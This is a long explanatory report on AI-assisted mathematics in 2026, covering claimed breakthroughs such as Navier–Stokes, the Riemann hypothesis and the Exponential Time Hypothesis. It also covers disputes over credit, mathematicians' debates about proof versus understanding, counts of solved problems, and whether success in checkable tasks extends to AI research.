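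Some mathematicians changed their minds about AI within months. In an interview published in December 2025, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription, according to *From Solvers to Research*. By August 2026 he was reporting that the best models surpassed him on some tasks. Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, writes in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that she did not believe AI could solve major problems until she saw it for herself at the end of July. She adds that a single prompt could now solve some problems she had tried and failed to solve.

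### OpenAI's ten advances

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits all ten results to an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. Three of them give an idea of the range:

- **Non-sofic groups.** A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can imitate any finite part of it with as few errors as one likes. The question of whether every group is sofic goes back to work by Mikhail Gromov in 1999. Astra constructed one that is not.
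- **Sphere packing.** In three dimensions, equal balls can fill at most about 74% of space. In most higher dimensions nobody knows the maximum, so mathematicians prove upper bounds on it. Astra found a lower upper bound for high dimensions.
- **Multicolour Ramsey numbers.** Join every pair among n points with a line in one of k colours. If n is large enough, some triangle must have all three sides in one colour. With two colours this happens from 6 points on, and with three colours from 17.

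The Ramsey problem is to determine how fast that threshold grows with k. If a colouring has no such triangle, two copies of it can be joined with a new colour without creating one, because the new lines form no triangle among themselves. Each extra colour therefore at least doubles the number of points that can be coloured this way, so the threshold grows at least as fast as a constant times 2^k. Astra proved that it grows faster than c^k for every constant c, which settled one of Erdős's problems.

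The sphere-packing result is relevant to the debate about counterexamples because an upper bound has to hold for every possible arrangement of balls, so Astra could not have proved it by finding a single example. By August, AI was proving general statements as well as finding constructions. Thomas Bloom considered the new breakthrough more important than the unit distance disproof, according to 新智元's *突发！OpenAI下一代AI攻克10项菲尔兹奖级难题* (2026), a Chinese news report.

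OpenAI's staff prepared the manuscripts with Astra's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the ten formal proofs contain no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing step in Lean, so the proofs are complete. Someone still has to confirm that each formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Benjamin Collas (2026), a mathematician at Kyoto University, cites a project whose members discovered halfway through that Lean had accepted a different theorem from the one they meant to prove. Collas therefore wants to know who wrote the formal statement and whether it was final before the model started.

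The price attracted at least as much attention as the proofs. OpenAI estimated that the tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for AI, would cost roughly $2,000 for all ten solutions, or about $200 each. Some readers, including Collas and the programmer Simon Willison, took this to mean $2,000 per solution. Willison (2026) also noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post named after the announcement, that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving.

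According to 新智元, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other problems without success. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), quoted a rumour from a mathematician's blog that there had been about 500 attempts. OpenAI has not confirmed that number. If it is right, and each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the search cost about $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. That is close to the average in the main *FrontierMath Erdős* test and 50 times the price implied by the announcement.

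Within a week, mathematicians had pointed to earlier work that contradicted OpenAI's claim that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University objected that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a paper he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. He accused the company of research misconduct in Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, found that the key step towards the non-sofic group combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those ideas in the paper, but criticised the company for leaving them out of its publicity.

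OpenAI changed the wording and promised small updates to the paper. The objections do not invalidate the theorems, but they change what can be concluded from them about the state of mathematics before Astra. People were already making progress on these two problems, and the model finished that work. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the non-sofic argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

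### What the essays meant by a golden age

Lynch's essay, which he also posted on his blog ThatsMaths, gives the most weight to the unit distance result. He first reports that several AI models earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, as only 1% of the students did. Because olympiad problems have known solutions, he then turns to research, where the unit distance problem is the only one he names. He calls its solution "a major breakthrough" and has no doubt that many more will follow soon.

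For Lynch, a golden age would bring many more solved problems and a new way of working. He expects people to have computers search huge numbers of possibilities and pick out new and interesting results. He also suggests, half-jokingly, that AI succeeds because two heads are better than one and a model has absorbed the work of far more people than that. One disproof is weak evidence for such confidence. The July refutations and OpenAI's ten results would have been much stronger evidence, but Lynch mentions none of them in the essay.

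Lynch has doubts too. He wonders whether AI can form interesting conjectures, and what would happen if a machine's proof were beyond human understanding. The essay ends with "enormous uncertainties and risks", which the headline leaves out.

Trefor Bazett, who teaches mathematics at the University of Victoria in Canada, had used the phrase in an earlier essay for The Conversation, which Stuff republished. Bazett calls the unit distance problem the most significant one AI had solved, but he is more interested in what people did next. About a week after the AI's disproof, which built on the work of earlier mathematicians, people adapted its central technique to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

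He takes the phrase "golden age" from a preprint in Ramsey theory, the field of the colouring problem above. The researchers ran exhaustive computer searches for examples. An AI model then guessed a general pattern, proved it, and helped them translate the proof into a language that a computer can check. Bazett uses the phrase to describe this combination of people, AI, conventional computing and proof checkers, which together achieve what none could alone. He doesn't expect machines to take over, and he points out that people were still producing most new results each month.

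His evidence fits his claim better than Lynch's does, because both of his examples show people and machines building on each other's work. But his estimate of AI's limits later looked too low. He described the Millennium Prize Problems as completely out of reach, and on 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations.

In a third version of the golden age, people outside universities can take part in research. Fortune (2026) reported that Garry Tan, the president of the startup investor Y Combinator, greeted the Jacobian result as the return of the "gentleman scientist", who pursues research without a university post. Quanta Magazine describes a more ordinary example, Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics. He takes ideas from language models, works until he understands them, and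 then simplifies and generalises them. Since he began posting on Bloom's website of Erdős problems, others have been inviting him to collaborate.

That website also helps to explain why so much of the early evidence came from Erdős's problems. Quanta Magazine reports that most of them are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other fields. They range from minor puzzles to famous conjectures, so a model of almost any ability can solve a few. The problems were scattered across more than a thousand papers and many letters until Bloom collected them in one place and worked out what the unclear ones meant. According to Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, the AI companies realised that such a list could serve as a benchmark.

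Anyone who judged all of mathematics by the Erdős problems would therefore have been too optimistic. OpenAI's ten results were a broader sample, since only two answered questions from Erdős and the others included work on operator algebras, quantum complexity and cryptography. But OpenAI had selected those ten itself.

### Tao, Avigad and Collas on what mathematics is for

Some mathematicians were less optimistic. On 2 August Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, wrote that language models posed "an existential threat to the mathematical community", according to Coda Story. A week before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Kirwin Hampshire had described "a profound spiritual crisis" in the essay *The Dark Night of Mathematics*.

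Terence Tao (2026) offered a calmer response in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, which is based on a lecture he gave in July at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research-level work at a reasonable cost, and asks what mathematicians want from their subject.

His partial list includes solving problems, building theories, understanding the world, training young people and making things of lasting beauty. In the past, progress on one of these goals usually helped the others. Someone who solved a hard problem often invented a technique that students then learned and other people applied elsewhere. Mathematicians could therefore use the number of solved problems as a rough measure of progress on the other goals. Tao warns that AI may break this link through Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops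 being reliable once people make it their target. AI companies have a financial reason to focus on solving problems, because solutions make good announcements.

Tao works out what a solved problem is supposed to achieve by starting from "solve as many problems as possible" and repairing the goal each time it fails. He ends with five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone verifies that it is correct.
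3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. It becomes part of the standard theory that students learn, often with a better proof than the first one.

AI speeds up the first two stages most. Tao expects its explanations to improve, but he notes that a model's polished writing can make the hard steps of a proof look as easy as the routine ones. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave traces of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and these show readers where to slow down. He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable, and the one that AI can speed up least.

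Producing proofs faster doesn't speed up a field if mathematicians are already digesting them as fast as they can. Suppose they can digest 8 proofs a month, and AI raises the number of new proofs from 10 a month to 1,000. The field still absorbs 8 a month, but its backlog grows by 992 a month instead of 2. Tao calls this a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance, and he thinks journals, prizes and hiring will cope badly with it because mathematicians designed them for scarcity. He wants the profession to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining, refereeing and organising results. He also proposes that people should not publish a result, even one with a computer-verified proof, unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it.

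Collas takes a similar distinction further. He calls theorems, proofs and counterexamples the "residue" of mathematical work, and human understanding its product. By understanding he means the ability to choose good questions and definitions, which each person has to develop for themselves. On this view, AI has made the residue very easy to produce, but understanding is as scarce as before. He sums this up as "compression is not acceleration", because shortening the time from a question to a proof does not shorten the time from a proof to understanding. The gap between the mathematics that exists and the mathematics people understand therefore widens.

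His best example, which doesn't involve AI, is William Thurston's work in the 1970s on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Thurston proved so much that within a couple of years other mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject. His pace had driven away the people who would have worked on the many good questions he insisted were left.

Avigad agrees that mathematicians need to decide what they value, but he thinks the debate has become too narrow. Both Tao's lecture and a panel at the same congress were mainly about language models that prove theorems. Avigad's "AI for mathematics" also includes proof assistants, programs that search for solutions to logical constraints, and neural networks that find patterns in mathematical data. He expects these tools to help people explore and discover new phenomena. He complains that the race to settle famous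 conjectures is "sucking the air out of the room".

Avigad rejects the idea that mathematicians are competing with AI, since people who drive cars are not trying to outrun them. He recalls that in 1964 the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel feared that the fashion for abstraction would kill mathematics before the end of the century, which did not happen. Avigad's optimism depends on mathematicians helping to develop the new tools, but he says the profession has driven away many of the young people who know how to do this by giving them no credit for it. He also worries that mathematics will lose much of its purpose if scientists and engineers come to rely on AI's answers without using mathematics to understand what they are doing.

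Others were more cheerful about the proofs. Urs Schreiber, in *On the future of mathematics in the dawning age of AI*, compares the change to the steam engine, which ruined people who cared about horses and helped those who cared about transport. Like Collas, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) rejects the view that the main purpose of mathematics is to prove theorems, but it welcomes AI's help with proofs that people have failed to find. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) argues that mathematics without AI has no future as an academic field, though people would still be needed to teach it.

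These writers mostly agree about what AI could do in August, but they disagree about what would count as success. Matthew Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, doubts that mathematicians ever agreed on this. He asks whether their goal is to help people understand mathematics or to discover more of it. Someone who wants discoveries could reasonably call August 2026 the start of a golden age, but the number of new theorems was not enough to show whether people understood mathematics better.

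### Golden age or dark age?

By the autumn, writers who used the phrase "golden age" usually added a warning. On 18 October, Tao's blog published *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics*, a guest post by Francesco Maggi (2026), a mathematician at the University of Texas at Austin. In Maggi's golden age, universities and laboratories use AI to train a new generation of scientists, and research stays open and independent. In his dark age, a few people control the production of knowledge and gradually lose the ability to understand it. He expects the future to combine the two.

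Maggi writes that scientific output would also rise spectacularly in the dark age, at least in the short term. So we can't tell which of his two futures is coming from the unit distance disproof, OpenAI's ten results, or any count of solved problems. Better signs would be how many people can explain the new results and how many of them work outside the AI companies.

At the end of October, Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford held a meeting on AI at the Royal Society in London. According to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, the lecture hall was packed and more than 750 people watched online. Green opened by saying that a golden age was possible, but that "much of what we value is under threat". Lynch's tone had also changed. Three months after his hopeful essay, he published a column in the Irish Examiner titled *The end of maths as we know it?* (2026).

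### Do more proofs bring more understanding?

Some proofs have so far added nothing to anyone's understanding. Tao reports that Bloom's website already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but no expert has volunteered to check a substantial number of them, and some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to. According to Maggi, Lean proofs of the hardest theorems can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, which nobody can read directly, and the model's translation into ordinary language seems to get messier and less faithful as the Lean proof gets longer.

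By contrast, outside mathematicians quickly checked, shortened and explained the unit distance proof. OpenAI's August announcement lists five later papers that build on the disproof. They include the paper on the sum-product conjecture and one by Goh and Hatami on communication complexity, which studies how much information two parties must exchange to solve a problem together. The proof went through the first four of Tao's stages within weeks, so an AI proof can quickly increase understanding.

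But the unit distance proof had unusual advantages. It was short, OpenAI had recruited experts to study it, and specialists badly wanted to know why a conjecture they had believed turned out to be false. Few of the proofs waiting on Bloom's website are likely to get such attention. Collas writes that a machine's proof adds nothing to what the field understands until someone has worked through it. The same is true of a person's proof, but the person who finds it usually understands it already and can explain it to others.

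The science writer Ananyo Bhattacharya suggested in the Spectator in May that AI might also discourage people from spending years on more illuminating proofs of theorems a machine has already proved, because most of the prestige goes to whoever is first. The unit distance problem contradicts the strong form of this claim, since experts began improving the proof at once. But Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, provided some evidence for a weaker form when he told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore".

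A large supply of proofs could still help a field that can digest only 8 a month. Its members could study the best 8 of 1,000 instead of the best 8 of 10, if they had an easy way to find them. Tao thinks AI could help filter out papers with poor verification, missing credit or incoherent writing, though he doesn't believe it can replace human referees. AI could also speed up the readers' own work. Despite his warnings, Collas says that a doctoral student can now spend an afternoon testing an idea that would once have taken months to test, and find out much sooner that it was the wrong question.

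Whether understanding keeps up therefore depends partly on the number of trained readers, and Maggi argues that society will need many more mathematicians. In the United States, however, research funding and doctoral admissions were already falling before the summer's results. Fortune reported in July that federal funding for mathematics research had fallen by roughly 72%, and that autumn admissions to doctoral programmes at top research universities were down 15%, the second fall in two years.

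## Did mathematics speed up after May 2026?

After the unit distance disproof, Thomas Bloom expected similar successes in many other areas, and Timothy Gowers bet that AI would soon solve many more hard problems. In his paper with colleagues, Noga Alon wrote that the result had convinced him that the potential impact was "hard to overestimate". By early December, AI had helped solve two Millennium Prize Problems and had settled many less famous questions. The forecasts about solved problems were right, but it is harder to say whether mathematics as a whole sped up, because most mathematicians spend little time on famous problems.

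### What grew out of the disproof

Sawin's lower bound of n^1.014 was improved within weeks. His proof leaves open the choice of several whole numbers, and better choices give a larger exponent. Among these choices are a set T of primes, used to build the infinite tower of fields, and a set S of primes, whose factors supply the steps of length 1. The condition that keeps the tower infinite limits S. Each prime in S has weight 2 if it splits in the tower's starting field and 1 if it does not, and the total weight can be at most (m − 1)²/4 − m − 1, where m is the number of primes in T. This limit is 69 when T has 20 primes and 1,021 when it has 67. A larger T therefore allows many more primes in S, but each prime added to T also makes the discriminant larger, which lowers the exponent.

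Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, used an optimisation program to make these choices. The program makes random changes to a population of 24 candidates, repairs those that break the rules, and keeps the best. A run of 160 generations took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer and raised the exponent to 1.0152 without changing Sawin's T. Enlarging T to 67 primes raised it to 1.031. Emmerich works in a faculty of information technology and writes that he is not a specialist in algebraic number theory, so the disproof gave people outside the field something they could improve.

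Naslund soon passed these figures by improving both the choice of primes and the estimates in the argument, reaching an exponent of 1.0358 on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. Later in June, contributors to the same discussion reported exponents above 1.036, the highest that Emmerich lists. Ignoring constants, the factor n^0.036 reaches 2 at about 230 million points, while the corresponding factor in Sawin's bound reaches 2 at about 3 × 10^21 points.

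An exponent of 1.036 is still only about a tenth of the way from 1 to 4/3, the exponent in the 1984 upper bound. A week after the announcement, Senger (2026) published *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, an unfinished attempt to show that 4/3 is too high. He had hoped that a method that worked for a similar problem about dot products would work here too, and he released the document because of the new interest in the question.

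The unit distance disproof also helped Bloom and three colleagues, who adapted the model's technique to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture is about how many different sums and how many different products can be made from two members of a set of n real numbers, where the same number may be used twice. The numbers from 1 to n give only 2n − 1 sums but nearly n² products, while the first n powers of 2 give few products and many sums. According to the conjecture, at least one of the two counts is always n^(2−o(1)) or more. Bloom and his colleagues showed that for infinitely many n there are sets for which both counts are below n^(2−c), where c is a fixed positive number.

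The disproof now has two Lean versions, one with 14,831 lines and the other with about 33,000. Both assume two earlier theorems without proof, so they establish the result only if those theorems are correct.

In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) describe Theo, a system that uses AI coding agents to translate research papers into Lean. They have applied it to two OpenAI manuscripts and five papers from a leading computer science conference. They defend assuming earlier results and compare this to refereeing, where a referee checks a paper's argument without rechecking everything it cites. A wrong definition is a more serious risk, because Lean would then check a different theorem. Theo guards against this by trying to prove simple known facts about each new definition, since a failure may mean the definition is wrong.

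### From Navier–Stokes to the Riemann hypothesis

Work that followed directly from the disproof was useful but concerned only a few problems. The case that mathematics sped up depends much more on what AI did elsewhere between September and November.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

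There is a dispute over how much of the idea was the AI's own. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he was doing with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Live Science reports that OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the two months before could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, people chose the approach and the agents carried it through, which would still be a large achievement but a less autonomous one than the unit distance proof.

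On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that blowup can happen in the Navier–Stokes equations without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026), Terence Tao describes the proofs as heavily AI-assisted. Both have computer-checkable versions. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis as the second and third Millennium problems to be solved, after Grigori Perelman's solution of the Poincaré conjecture in 2003.

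OpenAI's largest release came on 6 October, with papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI also said the model had tried about 4,000 problems, a kind of figure it had left out in May. The model therefore produced results on about 9% of the problems it tried and full solutions to about 6%. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

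People did very little of the work on each problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000.

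One of the October results answers a question that grew out of David Hilbert's 1900 list of problems. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known this for whole-number solutions since 1970. The proof is 62 pages long and depends on two other results from the same release.

OpenAI also proved the Falconer distance conjecture, which is related to Erdős's questions about distances. In the plane, the conjecture is that for any closed and bounded set of fractal dimension greater than 1, the distances between its points form a set of positive length. By 10 November, Inami, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the proof of Falconer distance conjecture*, had rewritten the proof in 20 pages for graduate students.

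Later in October AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. Under the hypothesis, any algorithm must take at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above 0, but the new algorithm takes only 2^(o(n)). That can still be far more than any fixed power of n, so whether P equals NP remains open.

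OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October with a proof in Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. As with the unit distance problem, models from two companies solved it, so the success did not depend on a single company's methods.

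The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the claim that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from a set that mathematicians already understand. OpenAI's October release had included a weaker result, that no zero has real part above 7/8. The zeros control how regularly the prime numbers occur, so both statements limit how far the number of primes below x can be from its predicted value. For x = 10^24, the error is at most roughly 10^21 by the October result and 10^12 by the full hypothesis, ignoring smaller factors. Human experts had worked through the October proof within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

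On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the full hypothesis and a more general version. Alpöge guided the approach, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). This made it a joint result, unlike the one OpenAI announced in May. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it within a day.

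Much of that length was unnecessary. Landymore reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge described a written version of over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was 60,000. Five days after the announcement, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, more than 200 times shorter than the first. Michael Rubinstein confirmed the shorter version by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

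### Counting the most-discussed problems

A few spectacular results could come from lucky choices of problem. A fixed list is a better test because it includes the problems that nobody solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and looked at when each was resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, during the wave of AI results, which is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four, so the annual rate over those six months was sixteen times the record.

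The same analysis is relevant to the caution about counterexamples that Gowers and others voiced in May. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. The two samples overlap, so they are not fully independent, but neither supports the idea that AI is mainly good at counterexamples.

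A low share of counterexamples among AI's results does not by itself prove that AI is good at general proofs, so it needs to be compared with the share among people's results. Suppose a list has 95 true conjectures and 5 false ones, and an AI proves 8 of the true ones and refutes 2 of the false ones. Counterexamples are then a fifth of its results, even though it succeeds on 40% of the false conjectures and about 8% of the true ones. People working on such a list would also find few counterexamples. If AI were unusually good at finding them, its share should be higher than the human share, but its actual share is slightly lower.

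The cautious assessments made in May fairly described the evidence at the time. The famous results of the next two months, such as the Jacobian result, were also refutations. General proofs became common among the prominent results only from August, and by December AI was no longer confined to counterexamples. Gowers had not claimed that it would be. He won the bet he made in May, although a count of solved problems can't show whether any of the proofs surprised him as much as the cap-set solution did.

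### What the count leaves out

Papers mention some problems more often partly because those problems are famous. Companies prefer famous problems because solving them makes news, so they may spend far more on the top 100 than on the thousands ranked lower. A jump in solutions to the top 100 could therefore overstate how much mathematics as a whole sped up.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) tries to measure importance more directly than djbinder's list does. Language models compared pairs of problems and judged which mattered more, and a statistical model turned those judgments into a ranking. Leech and colleagues report that the October release included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems, so this list also shows a large jump. But the two lists are not fully independent, because ProofAtlas uses fame as one of its criteria and its models learned what matters in mathematics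 from the same literature that djbinder counted.

ProofAtlas also marks 243 of the 500 problems as open but solved in some special cases. Much progress in mathematics consists of such partial results, which a count of complete solutions doesn't include.

A fixed list of open problems also runs out. Suppose it starts with 100 problems and AI solves 32% of the remaining ones every six months. It would solve 32 in the first half-year, then about 22, 15 and 10. The number solved per half-year would fall by two thirds in a year and a half, even if AI got no worse. The decline would probably be steeper in practice, because the hardest problems would be left until last. Tao wrote that people were mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted the day after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement.

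Tao also warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising directions to themselves. The number of solved problems could then rise while mathematicians share fewer of the ideas that lead to new problems.

Solving a problem can leave a field with fewer results it can rely on. Computer scientists had shown that many problems are hard if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, is true. The refutation in October undercut those arguments, so some questions that had seemed nearly settled are open again. djbinder's method would count the refutation only as one more solved problem.

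The count is weak evidence about ordinary research, in which most mathematicians work on questions that few other people have heard of. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked at several measures of mathematical discovery and concluded that a speed-up was likely but hard to measure. The main preprint server received 743 new combinatorics papers in July, up from 377 in January and a monthly average of 368 in 2025. According to the analysis, these figures should not be treated as counts of discoveries, since AI also makes papers faster to write.

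Older lists of problems gave mixed evidence at that time. From 2019 to 2025, people solved slightly under two a year of the 100 open problems on the mathematician Ben Green's list. In about the first seven months of 2026, people or AI settled two more and half of a third. But the Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, showed no acceleration, and none of its 17 solutions came from AI. Both counts predate the October release, so they show how uneven the change was in the summer but not how much had changed by December.

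Bloom's list of Erdős problems is long enough for a statistical test but lacks a reliable baseline. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 of its problems changed from "open" to "solved", or between five and six a month. Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some of the 111 were solved years before the site was updated. The August analysis also found an unexplained increase in solutions in 2024, so the rise in 2026 did not start from a steady rate.

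Some valuable work would not appear in any of these counts. In August, students at the California Institute of Technology announced a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to try to solve open problems. Several thousand people signed a letter against it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the two sides agreed in September to change the goal to finding new proofs of old results, including one whose 250-page proof fills a 1963 issue of a journal. A proof of that result that students could follow would be useful to mathematics, even though it would not solve an open problem.

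A machine-checked proof that nobody understands may or may not count as progress, depending on what one wants from mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight, so they would leave the Riemann result out of the count. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical uses for any of the October results, but he was confident that some would follow once people understood the ideas.

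It is also hard to know what mathematicians would have achieved without AI. Landymore mentions a mathematician who had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for over a decade and released a proof early because of Anthropic's announcement. If that proof is correct, AI brought the solution forward very little. But few of the other 31 problems in djbinder's count are likely to have been close to a human solution, since people had never solved more than four in a year.

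### What the disproof could predict in May

Forecasts made during the year were wrong in both directions. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that AI would solve almost all current questions, "say 99%", by the end of 2026, as the August analysis records. Only 32 of djbinder's 100 problems were solved in the six months to early December, far fewer than Naskręcki's forecast implied. In October Tao said on a podcast that the Riemann hypothesis was beyond current AI and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Zador points out in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof came five weeks later.

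Yafah Edelman's median date for when most of the Millennium Prize Problems would be solved was 2032, and that forecast has held up better so far. Three of the seven now have solutions, so one more would make a majority.

The May proof was a useful guide to how AI would succeed, because many of the later results also apply known ideas in fields where hardly anyone expected them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer writes that one of his favourite techniques, which replaces a geometric space with an object from the theory of dynamical systems, appears in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". According to Zador, even the Riemann proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics.

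The later results also show abilities that the disproof gave little evidence of. The October proof about the zeta function takes 199 pages and builds a new tool, while the model's answer in May was about three pages long. The October results also covered hundreds of problems across most areas of mathematics, rather than a single problem. And nothing in May indicated that a company could usefully set 10,000 agents to work on one problem.

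Most of the later successes also came from newer models. GPT-5.5, which was already on sale in May, solved none of the problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*. A forecaster who assumed in May that the models would not improve would have expected a modest number of further results, mostly on problems that experts had overlooked. Predicting the autumn's results required assuming that the models would keep improving quickly, and the evidence for that came more from their record over the previous three years than from the proof itself.

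## Does success in mathematics carry over to AI research and laboratory science?

Experts could judge the unit distance proof within days because they needed only the argument. In many other fields, someone has to run an experiment to learn whether an idea works. MIRI expected AI's success in mathematics to carry over to AI research because so many of that field's outputs are also easy to check. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had published figures on how much of their own research AI was doing, and both had announced results in biology.

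### Why checkable tasks come first

A task is checkable if a proof checker, a test or an expert can reliably tell whether the output is right. Checkability helps with training because companies train reasoning models partly by letting them attempt a task many times and reinforcing the attempts that score well. A proof checker or a software test can easily score huge numbers of attempts. Checkability also helps after training. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts is useful if a test picks out the success automatically, but much less useful if an expert has to study all 100 answers.

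Epoch AI's results fit this explanation. It looked for a recent acceleration in AI's abilities and found one in three of its four measures, and those three mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch AI noted that companies had deliberately trained models for these subjects and that automatic checking is easy in both.

The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 test, improved at a steady rate. Models taking the test must write working code in at most five attempts and without outside tools, and recent training had not focused on such conditions. A computer can score this code too, so easy checking may not be enough to speed up progress unless a company also trains its models for the task. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the first reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

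Much of AI research can be checked in the same way. An engineer can time a program before and after a change, and a researcher can see whether a new training method raises a model's score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. As with the unit distance problem, people set the goal and the standard of success before the model began.

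It is much harder to check whether a researcher chose the right question. A team that spends six months on one idea learns little about the ideas it turned down, and a disappointing result may come from a bad idea or from a good one handled badly. Interpretations are also hard to check, because two competent people can disagree about what the same experiment means.

A slow test also takes away much of AI's advantage, even if the test is reliable. An agent can try 48 ideas a day if each test takes half an hour, but only 52 a year if each takes a week. Choosing which ideas to try first then matters a great deal.

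### Did OpenAI get its research intern?

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced two internal OpenAI goals, which MIRI quotes in its memo. The first was to have, by September 2026, an AI system running on several hundred thousand GPUs (chips used for AI) that could do the work of a research intern. The second was "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that by its own measurements it had met the first goal.

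OpenAI counted a system as a research intern if people could direct it through clearly specified pieces of research, some of them large enough to occupy a skilled researcher for several days. The company did not report whether the system ran on as many chips as Altman had planned.

OpenAI's staff used agents heavily. By mid-August, they used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, whereas before June the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company noted that they also had much more computing power.

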